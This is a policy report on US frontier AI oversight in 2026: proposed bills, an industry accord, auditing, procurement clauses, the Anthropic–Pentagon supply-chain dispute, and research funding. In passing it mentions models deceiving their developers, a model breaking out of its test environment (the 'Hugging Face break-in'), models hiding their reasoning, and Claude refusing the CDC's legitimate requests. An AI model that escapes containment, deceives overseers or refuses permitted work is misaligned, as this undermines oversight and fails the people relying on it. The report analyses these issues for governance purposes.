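|---|---|---|---|
| Date | September 2025 | June 2026 | July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above the compute threshold | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $50 million, with a "large" class above $500 million | Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
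| Who checks | The Energy Department | Licensed private auditors | Independent auditors, plus licensed ones for the very largest developers |
| State role | No clause overriding state law | A section on the "federalization" of state laws on model development | State attorneys general can opt in to receive certain reports |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not passed | Discussion draft | Not passed |

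Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar a developer from releasing an advanced model unless it took part in an Energy Department testing programme and supplied what officials asked for, including the model's weights. A developer that broke this rule would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. Because the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, officials who found one dangerous would still need some other power to stop its release.

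Compulsory testing would also fall short of its aims unless the government expanded its testing body. Suppose Congress gave the government 30 days to review each model and let the developer release it if the deadline passed. Two teams, each spending the full 30 days on a review, could complete about 24 reviews a year (2 × 365 / 30). If developers released 36 qualifying models in a year, a third of them would reach the public without a full review, even if every developer obeyed the law. If Congress instead made developers wait until the review was finished, the queue would keep growing and companies would have good grounds to complain.

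### How licensed auditors would work

Obernolte's approach reduces the government's workload by having licensed private auditors, called independent verification organisations, check developers' compliance. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Applicants would submit a plan describing their tests, their staff's qualifications, how they would keep their methods current, and how they would make developers correct problems. The under secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate.

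The bill separates two checks that the Accord combines. Every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether the framework was good enough, so one that followed lax rules could pass the audit but fail the assessment.

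Developers pay auditors, so auditors may hesitate to give bad news. Under Obernolte's proposal, an auditing organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives auditors a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable flaw, which would bury the important ones. The independence requirement could also rule out many of the people who know frontier models best.

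The definition of adequate safety is the bill's most debatable part. Under it, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $1 billion, so a developer that could show $2 billion in expected benefits might pass. Many people would reject that trade-off, particularly if the benefits went to customers and the damage fell on everyone else. But the test could also allow a useful model that an absolute safety standard would block forever. Congress could keep the comparison and add an upper limit on the probability of the worst outcomes.

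Obernolte did address two weaknesses in the current arrangements. A developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. Companies that redacted information from their published reports would have to justify the redactions under standards that the under secretary could set.

He also narrowed a useful provision on critical safety incidents. In June, Obernolte and Trahan counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as such an incident, which would have covered many near misses. The July bill replaces that with actual harm from a catastrophic risk, though it also adds some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Both texts include loss of control, so the Hugging Face break-in would arguably count under either.

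The coverage rules could leave out some dangerous developers. A laboratory that spent billions on research but sold almost nothing would fall below the revenue threshold. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the compute and money thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

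None of these proposals is close to passing. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of an earlier House task force on AI, and called consensus "elusive". Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The case for pledges

Pledges are quick to agree on. The companies signed the Accord on 29 September and have to hire auditors by 31 December. Legislation can take longer. If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 February 2027, large developers would not have to publish their frameworks until 1 February 2028. But California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, almost exactly the Accord's timetable. Legislators had spent most of that year writing it, so the delay came from reaching agreement rather than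 from the legal form.

Companies can also revise a pledge as they learn. Nobody yet knows the best way to monitor thousands of AI agents or to detect a model that hides its reasoning, and a statute that required today's methods could force companies to keep using them after better ones appeared. But a company can weaken its standards just as easily, perhaps in the week before an important launch. Congress can keep most of the flexibility by putting the duty in the statute and leaving the technical detail to regulations. The FRONTIER Act does this and requires an annual review of the framework rules.

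The administration's favourite argument for pledges is that they avoid a licensing system. Vice President JD Vance said on the day of the signing that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A regulator that must approve every model could become slow or favour the president's friends. But officials held back two companies' models in June without any licensing law, and the FRONTIER Act would license auditors, not models.

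Pledges also depend on the threat of stricter government action. Company sources told Axios in May that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). If Congress stays deadlocked and the president keeps opposing new rules, that threat will fade, and the companies will have less reason to spend money on promises that nobody enforces.

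### The case for a statute

A statute is harder to abandon than a pledge or an executive order. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting duty on his first day back in office. His successor could drop the Accord just as quickly, and a company's next chief executive could do so even sooner. A statute would stay in force until Congress changed it, although officials who disliked it could underfund it or decline to enforce it. The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to this because the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who runs the system.

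Binding law would also treat competitors equally. The Accord places costs on only six companies, which do not include Amazon or Microsoft. Among the six, a company that hires a demanding auditor pays more than one that hires a lenient auditor. A legal minimum would remove much of this disadvantage for cautious companies. The spending thresholds in the FRONTIER Act would spare almost every startup the compliance costs that critics usually say favour large companies. American law would still do little to restrain foreign developers that do not operate in the United States.

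Of the advantages of binding law, court review has the strongest support from the events of 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to publish draft regulations and consider public comments before adopting them, and a developer could ask a judge to overturn an unlawful rule. Companies have no such protection when the White House makes a request by phone. But litigation can delay urgent safety measures for months, so a law that lets officials issue emergency orders needs to keep those orders in force for a short time while a judge considers them.

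Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* cites a 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of American adults put rules for AI safety and data security ahead of fast innovation. Respondents were not choosing between particular bills, and their answers are not evidence of which rules would work. After Trump signed the June order, the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, asked Congress to make the government's review mandatory, according to California Insider's *Trump signs order seeking voluntary review of top AI models*.

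The arguments favour a short statute that leaves technical standards flexible. Congress could start with the Accord's four layers and add a deadline for completing audits and a penalty for ignoring them. The signatories have already agreed to the layers, so a company that means to keep its word would lose little. A company that objected would have to explain why it was willing to promise an audit but not to be legally required to have one.

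### How to tell whether a company kept its pledge

The White House has not said who will judge compliance in January. Outsiders can still look for specific evidence, and a company could publish most of it without revealing anything sensitive.

| Commitment | Evidence that a company kept it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team | A named leader who can delay a launch or pause a training run | The company renames an existing team and gives it no new authority |
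| External auditor | The auditor's name, fee arrangement, access and right to publish | The company announces a contract and nobody sees a finding |
| Control standards | Published requirements specific enough for the company to fail | The standards describe aims such as "robust monitoring" with no measure |
| Board review | The members' names, the date they met and the audit reports they read | The committee meets before the auditor has examined anything |

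The most informative result would be a company reporting that one of its own controls had failed. Complex controls rarely work perfectly the first time, so six clean reports in a row would suggest weak audits. A credible auditor will find something wrong, the company will say when it expects to fix the problem, and the auditor will check again after that date.

The task force can run a similar test on incident reporting. For every incident that becomes public, the task force could record when the company discovered the problem and told the government, and when the press found out. If officials keep learning of incidents from journalists, the companies are not reporting as they were told to. Publishing those dates once a year would also let Congress see whether reports arrive faster in states that fine companies for being late.

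## Buying AI and setting the contract terms

A government can bind an AI company by contract without passing a new law, because courts can enforce contracts. With Congress deadlocked, procurement (government purchasing) is the quickest way to make a developer's promises legally binding. But in 2026 the Pentagon used its position as a customer to demand fewer safety limits from a developer, and the dispute reached two federal courts.

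### How agencies buy frontier AI

Civilian agencies buy much of their software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government. In August and September 2025, the GSA agreed to several deals at nominal prices. OpenAI offered each agency a year of ChatGPT for $1, and Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. Agencies got the tools without waiting for Congress to fund them, but officials have little reason to spend weeks negotiating the terms of a $1 purchase.

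The Pentagon's agreements of July 2025 are larger. Anthropic's was for two years and up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon did not promise to spend that much. OpenAI's agreement was an "other transaction", a form exempt from most federal purchasing rules, so officials can negotiate nearly every clause.

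Many agencies never deal with the developer directly. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Cloud companies host the model, and defence contractors build it into their products. Users still accept the developer's usage policy, though they may have no direct contract with the developer.

A supplier also needs security approval. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 Claude received the highest FedRAMP cloud approval for unclassified work. Officials who grant these approvals check how well a company protects information, so a buyer has to find out separately whether the model gives correct answers, refuses reasonable requests or does things nobody asked for.

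### What the budget office requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the rules for civilian purchases. In memo M-25-22, issued in April 2025, it told agencies to:

- stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent;
- protect themselves against dependence on one supplier, for example through clear prices and the right to move their data elsewhere;
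- require notice before a supplier adds new AI features to a product;
- keep testing a system's performance during the contract;
- buy American AI where they can.

The memo exempts national security systems, so it did not govern the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

OMB's December 2025 memo M-26-04 carries out President Trump's order on ideological neutrality. An agency that buys a language model must include two "unbiased AI principles" in the contract. Truth-seeking means that the model's answers to factual questions should be accurate and indicate uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that the developer should not build partisan judgments into the model's answers. The supplier must provide its acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. If the supplier breaks the principles and does not fix the problem, the agency can end the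 contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

Neutrality will be hard to enforce because people disagree about which answers are partisan, whereas a tester can count factual errors. The list of documents is more useful, and OMB could extend it to cover tests for hacking, biological weapons and unsanctioned actions by writing another memo, without Congress. So far the administration has used contract terms more to control the politics of a model's answers than to learn how dangerous the model is.

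### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

By January 2026, Anthropic was giving the Pentagon more freedom than its commercial customers. The Pentagon's users could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal for its staff. Officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its limits on weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons when a mistake could kill people, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not considered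 when they wrote the existing rules. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but insisted that no supplier would have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk to national security, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

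At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in March that no administration had ever before applied the designation to an American company.

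The formal designation, dated 3 March, relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. The next morning he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

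### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court, Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Case number | 3:26-cv-01996 | 26-1049 |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on the military's sensitive computer systems | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
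| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions | 8 April: three judges declined to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September: the judges upheld the designation, 2–1 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the statute, which Congress wrote for adversaries who might sabotage a military system, did not apply to the company. Once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed a model, Anthropic cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what users type. By August the government had largely abandoned Michael's claim about secret access. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's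 remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic, and Lin found that this did not justify the penalties.

The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon more benefit of the doubt. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. Katsas wrote that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, as reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Their questions at a hearing in May had suggested they would side with the Pentagon, and Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular" overreach at that hearing and dissented in September.

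Some evidence supports Katsas's worry. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal like that during a battle could get people killed. But testers can look for this defect before they install any company's model, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers already test each new version of Claude Gov. Such refusals are a reason for a buyer to test carefully or choose another product, not evidence that the supplier is a saboteur.

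In early December 2026 the designation that the Washington judges upheld was still in force, so the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from the purchases covered by that designation. Lin's order blocked the other designation, as well as Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with the company. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

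On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

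The legal effect was always narrower than Hegseth announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write software for a military system. But they were describing the designation that Lin later struck down, and a cautious contractor would want the same assurance about the one that remains.

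### Who should decide what the military may do

Hegseth had a good argument about democracy. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but nobody elected Amodei. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden operations, officers would have to plan around several private policies that could change with each company's management. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses", but he accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

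Michael also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception. No commander could accept that arrangement in combat, though Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other part in operational decisions.

But the law leaves more open than "any lawful use" suggests. An agency can legally buy some commercial data about Americans and read their public posts. With a capable model, it could combine those records into a profile of almost every adult, a practice Congress has never debated. The Pentagon said in February that it did not intend to use AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). If so, Anthropic's limits were not blocking anything the Pentagon planned to do.

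A supplier can also refuse work that it considers wrong or thinks its product will do badly. Pfizer, for example, will not supply its drugs for executions, so prison officials have to look elsewhere. Developers know more than their customers about how their models fail, so the government needs them to be frank. If a company can lose the business of every defence contractor by refusing, its managers may agree to a use they consider unsafe or stop giving warnings. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its petition for rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warned of "substantial business uncertainty" in PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*.

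Other developers stayed in the market, though. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, even though Altman had said he shared Anthropic's two limits. On 31 August officials announced that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Any chilling effect is more likely to show up in the terms companies accept and the warnings they withhold, which outsiders can rarely see.

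The two sides' principles do not conflict, because the Pentagon can make "any lawful use" a condition of buying and a company can decline to sell. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude if it wanted another supplier. Even Lin's first order, in March, explicitly left the Pentagon free to switch (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Ending the contract would not have removed Claude from contractors' products, but the Pentagon could have changed its agreements with those contractors too. Lawfare, a legal publication, found that the government's worries about reliability were real but concluded that the designation went beyond the statute. Hegseth was entitled to look for another supplier, but he had no good reason to go further.

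### The clauses a buyer has to settle

Much of the dispute was about one clause, but a complete contract for frontier AI needs at least seven. Officials can choose a lighter or stricter version of each.

| Clause | Lighter version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | The supplier's standard usage policy | Any lawful use |
| Licence rights | Access while the contract lasts | A permanent right to use the model, with a copy of the weights |
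| Changes and withdrawal | The supplier updates or retires models when it likes | The agency approves each new version, and the old one stays available for a fixed time |
| Testing evidence | The public system card | Full test results, plus the agency's own tests before it accepts the model |
| Incident notice | The supplier decides what to report | A report within a fixed number of hours, including incidents that affected other customers |
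| Data | No training on the agency's data | The supplier cannot see the agency's data at all |
| Exit | The agency can cancel | The supplier helps with the move, at a price set in advance |

**Permitted uses.** A contract could allow any lawful use except for a short list, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, that would need written approval from the secretary and notice to Congress. Elected officials would keep the decision, and the supplier would know that these uses could not be approved casually. Someone also has to check that the agency follows the terms. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it could not enforce its own limits. An agency's inspector general, who already has access to classified work, could audit a sample of uses each year.

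Another option is to build limits into the product. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor, but a buyer should still ask who can switch off any such layer.

**Licence rights.** In March 2026 the GSA proposed a standard clause for civilian contracts that would give the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. The clause would stop a company from threatening to cut off an agency during a disagreement. But it would offer less protection than it appears to when the model runs on the company's own servers, because an agency cannot run a model without a copy of it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the agency may be left with a claim for damages and no working system.

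A developer also needs to be able to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. In June the government's export controls led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. An irrevocable licence with no exceptions could put a company in breach of contract for obeying a legal order. A better clause would guarantee a named version for the length of the contract unless the supplier documents a serious safety defect or a legal order requires it to withdraw the model. In either case, the supplier should provide a replacement.

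An agency could avoid the problem by holding the model's weights itself. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the vendor later decides. He is right about control but overstates the performance of open models, which he says have reached the frontier. UK AISI's tests put leading open models several months behind. That delay hardly matters for summarising documents, but could matter a great deal for defending a network against attackers with newer tools.

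**Changes and withdrawal.** A supplier that serves a model from its own cloud can replace it overnight, and the agency can then learn little about the new version from its tests of the old one. But an installed copy of Claude Gov stays the same until the Pentagon approves a complete replacement. This is safer for important work, although known flaws remain for longer. For ordinary office tasks, 30 days' notice and the option to delay an update would probably be enough.

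**Testing evidence.** A public system card describes tests that the developer chose. An agency needs results on its own work, including how often the model makes things up and how often it refuses legitimate requests. The CDC would have discovered the refusals with a few dozen trial questions. Several agencies could share the cost by asking CAISI to design common tests, if CAISI had the staff.

**Incident notice.** Federal buyers could copy New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The duty to report should cover failures in the company's own testing, because a model that breaks out of its test environment may do the same inside an agency. A clause that covered only government systems would not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

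The strictest privacy terms prevent the supplier from monitoring how its AI is used. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, so it cannot spot misuse or learn from errors. An agency that buys on such terms has to do that monitoring itself, and it should name the office responsible before the system goes live.

### Can buying power make AI safer?

Many AI policy proposals assume that a government can raise safety standards by refusing to buy from careless companies. This works only if the supplier wants the government's money more than it dislikes meeting the standards.

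Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The whole $200 million ceiling would be about 0.3% of that. The agreement was for two years, so the Pentagon could have spent at most $100 million a year on average.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in the quarter | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| The same rate for a full year | $5.6 billion | $68 billion |
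| The $200 million ceiling as a share of that | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| $100 million a year as a share of that | 1.8% | 0.15% |

When the Pentagon signed the agreement, it was a small but noticeable customer. A year later, it would have had to spend twelve times as much to make up the same share of the developer's revenue. Total federal business was probably larger than the agreement's ceiling, which leaves out sales through contractors and to other agencies, but even five times the ceiling would be about 1.5% of annual revenue. The civilian deals at $1 or less gave the GSA no financial leverage.

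The government was also competing for access to the product. In April 2026, less than two months after Trump's ban and while Lin's first order was in force, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Anthropic's Mythos. OMB was preparing procedures so that other agencies could follow. By June, agencies' technology chiefs were complaining that the White House had not told them clearly how to get and use the model (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*). A supplier can risk losing a dispute over its current model when it knows its customers badly want the next one.

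The designation was a much bigger threat to Anthropic than losing the contract. Defense News reported that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which would be at least ten times the contract's ceiling. The company has a legal interest in a high estimate, and its revenue still grew enormously. But the comparison shows that the government's leverage lies mainly in its influence over other companies' purchases. Federal agencies spend more than $700 billion a year on contracts of all kinds, so a rule about the AI that contractors use in government work would affect far more sales than a rule about agencies' own subscriptions.

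Officials have some leverage of other kinds:

- Only the government can clear a company for classified work, and some developers value that access and the prestige more than the revenue.
- An agency that can switch suppliers within weeks bargains from a stronger position than one that cannot. With three companies' models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon can now move at least some office work between them.
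- A single set of requirements for federal agencies, states and allied governments would give a company one large market to lose in place of many small ones.

An administration can use its buying power to lower safety standards as easily as to raise them. Hegseth made the government's heaviest threat of 2026 to get two restrictions removed, and Anthropic still refused. He said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Buying power therefore seems to work best on companies that do not care much about the term in question.

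Through contracts, agencies can realistically get evidence that a company already has, such as test results and incident reports, because supplying it takes little work. They can also get a safer version of the product for their own use, as they did with Claude Gov's separate security arrangements. They are unlikely to change how a company trains its next model or what it does with models that it never sells. Congress would have to regulate those directly. Congress should also require agencies to apply published criteria and get an independent review before excluding a supplier, so that a contracting rule meant for saboteurs isn't used to punish companies for disagreeing with the government.

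### Cheap deals that are hard to leave

A $1 price can lead to lock-in, where leaving a supplier is so hard that the customer stays even on bad terms. Suppose an agency gives 10,000 employees a nearly free assistant for a year. If the supplier then charges $30 a month for each employee, the bill rises to $3.6 million a year (10,000 × $30 × 12). By then employees will have built the tool into their routines, and the agency may have no budget for retraining them on another. xAI's 18-month offer runs out in the spring of 2027, and its renewal price will be a useful test of this risk.

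Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems was slow even though the president had ordered it. Scientific American reported that staff had to remove each connection separately, and that every replacement needed security approval before it could be used on a classified system. One expert told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

In March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. In June Michael said the transition was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that some classified work still ran on Claude on 11 September and that officials hoped to move the rest by October.

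An agency can measure its lock-in before a crisis by running a few important tasks on a rival supplier's model for a week each year and recording what broke, how long the repairs took and what they cost. If it cannot run this test, it has already lost most of its bargaining power. Keeping two suppliers costs more in licences, testing and training, so it makes sense mainly for work that cannot stop.

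### Buyers who cannot judge the product

Officials without technical knowledge can be too trusting or too suspicious. The CDC was too trusting when it bought a version of Claude that did not suit its work. Michael was too suspicious when he warned in his memo that Anthropic could shut Claude down remotely and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic fed it new data. Neither is possible with an installed copy, as the Pentagon's own engineers, who help test each new version, could have told him. Hegseth relied on the memo to designate Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, a security threat.

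A purchase is likely to go wrong if the agency's only evidence is the supplier's demonstration and public test scores, or if nobody at the agency can explain where the model runs and who can change it. Small agencies cannot each hire experts to evaluate a $1 subscription. The General Services Administration could keep a shared team to do this for them, and refuse to list a model until the team had tested it on ordinary government work.

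### When nobody is clearly responsible

The Maven Smart System shows how a chain of suppliers can hide who is responsible. Palantir, a data company, built Maven, and the US military uses it to find and rank targets. McNamee, in *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, cited Washington Post sources who said Claude was part of the system during the war with Iran, which began the day after Trump's ban. The military planned to keep using Claude until a replacement was ready. Ticong (2026), in *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, relayed a similar report from CBS News.

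Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

Each party can say that another was responsible. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see military prompts. The officers who approved targets may not have known whether a suggestion came from Claude, other software or an old database. Public evidence neither shows that Claude selected the school nor rules it out.

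A contract can make sure that investigators are able to find out who was to blame for a strike. The Pentagon could require Palantir, which builds Maven, to record which model produced each recommendation, what data it used, and which officer accepted it and how quickly. The contract could name the official responsible for the whole system, and require both Palantir and the model's developer to help with an inquiry. It could also require the military to tell the developer when a model has failed, with the secret details removed, so that the same error does not affect other customers.

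## Paying for research, compute and public models

A federal buyer can demand test results that a company already has, but not a safety method that nobody has invented. It also can't use a contract to fix free software that agencies and AI companies all rely on but none of them owns. Someone has to pay for this work before there is anything to buy, and companies often have too little reason to do it.

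### Why companies underfund some research

A published method for catching a deceptive AI model is a public good, meaning that many people can use it at once and it is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private firms invest too little in research because they bear the whole cost and capture only part of the benefit.

Suppose a reliable test for sabotage by AI agents would cost $10 million to develop. It would save the company that developed it $4 million, and save five other developers $3 million each once they read about it. The total benefit would be $19 million, but a company that paid the full cost itself would lose $6 million. The six could split the cost, but each would do better if the others paid. A government could pay the $10 million and publish the test.

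Arrow's argument is stronger for some kinds of research than others. Companies pay for safety work that improves their products, because customers want a model that follows instructions and keeps their data private. They have less reason to fund work that mainly protects people other than their customers, or tests that might show a finished model is too dangerous to sell.

Free software is a clearer case. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, the free program that then encrypted much of the web's traffic. The foundation behind OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, although some of the world's richest companies relied on its code.

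Who pays for independent evaluation is a bigger problem than how much it costs. Developers can easily afford to hire evaluators, but this creates the same conflict of interest as when companies pay their own auditors. Donors have provided some of the funding instead, as METR's fundraising shows. Governments could provide more, and public money would not depend on the interests of a few wealthy people.

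### Subsidies for rich companies, and for a race

Taxpayers have good reason to ask why an industry with this much revenue needs their help. A large part of any federal spending on compute goes to chipmakers and cloud companies. Companies can also benefit from their own gifts. In July 2026 Microsoft promised $60 million to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme for using AI in science. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, by Burt (2026), reports that $40 million of this is credits for Microsoft's own cloud and AI services, spread over three years. Researchers who build their work on those services may need public grants to keep using them when the credits run out.

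Safety research can also speed up AI development. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, who now works at CAISI, published a method for training AI systems on human preferences so that the systems would do what people intended. The method later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the competition that now worries many safety researchers.

These objections are reasons to choose projects carefully. A funder can ask whether a company would pay for the work anyway, and whether the result would help outsiders check and defend against AI more than it would help developers build stronger models. A public test for sabotage does well on both criteria, while a cheaper way to train large models fails them and should not get safety money. Where public money does help a company make a profit, the government could ask for shares in return, though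 that would make it a part-owner of the company.

### Grants

An agency that awards grants picks the best proposals and pays for the work in advance, whether or not it succeeds. Grants suit questions that nobody can yet turn into a specification, such as how to tell whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is really doing. In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, joined private donors to start a $20 million programme on the safety of systems that learn.

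Most of the recent AI-related grants have had aims other than safety. NSF awarded $83 million for data systems that support AI-driven science. In October 2026 the Energy Department announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Such programmes train people who may later work on safety, but do not require them to.

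The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the House discussion draft from June, contains a better-targeted grant. Maintainers of important open-source software could receive money to find and fix flaws, along with controlled access to some frontier models, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Companies would struggle to justify that spending to shareholders, though it would benefit almost everyone who uses a computer.

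A researcher may wait most of a year for a grant decision, and by then the model named in the proposal may be obsolete. Agencies could reduce this problem by approving a team and a research question, and letting the team choose the model later.

### Shared compute and the National AI Research Resource

A grant does little for a university team that cannot get enough chips. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) lets American researchers apply for time on computers that federal agencies, universities and companies contribute. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ran it as a pilot from January 2024 to January 2026. Shared computing suits experiments that are too large for one laboratory and not profitable enough for a company.

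The pilot had little computing capacity compared with the industry. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, an early analysis from a research centre at Georgetown University, put the pilot's total capacity at the equivalent of about 5,000 H100 chips, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The pilot offered enough computing time to train a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not enough to train GPT-4. According to some estimates CSET cited, Meta and Microsoft had each already bought 30 times as many H100s.

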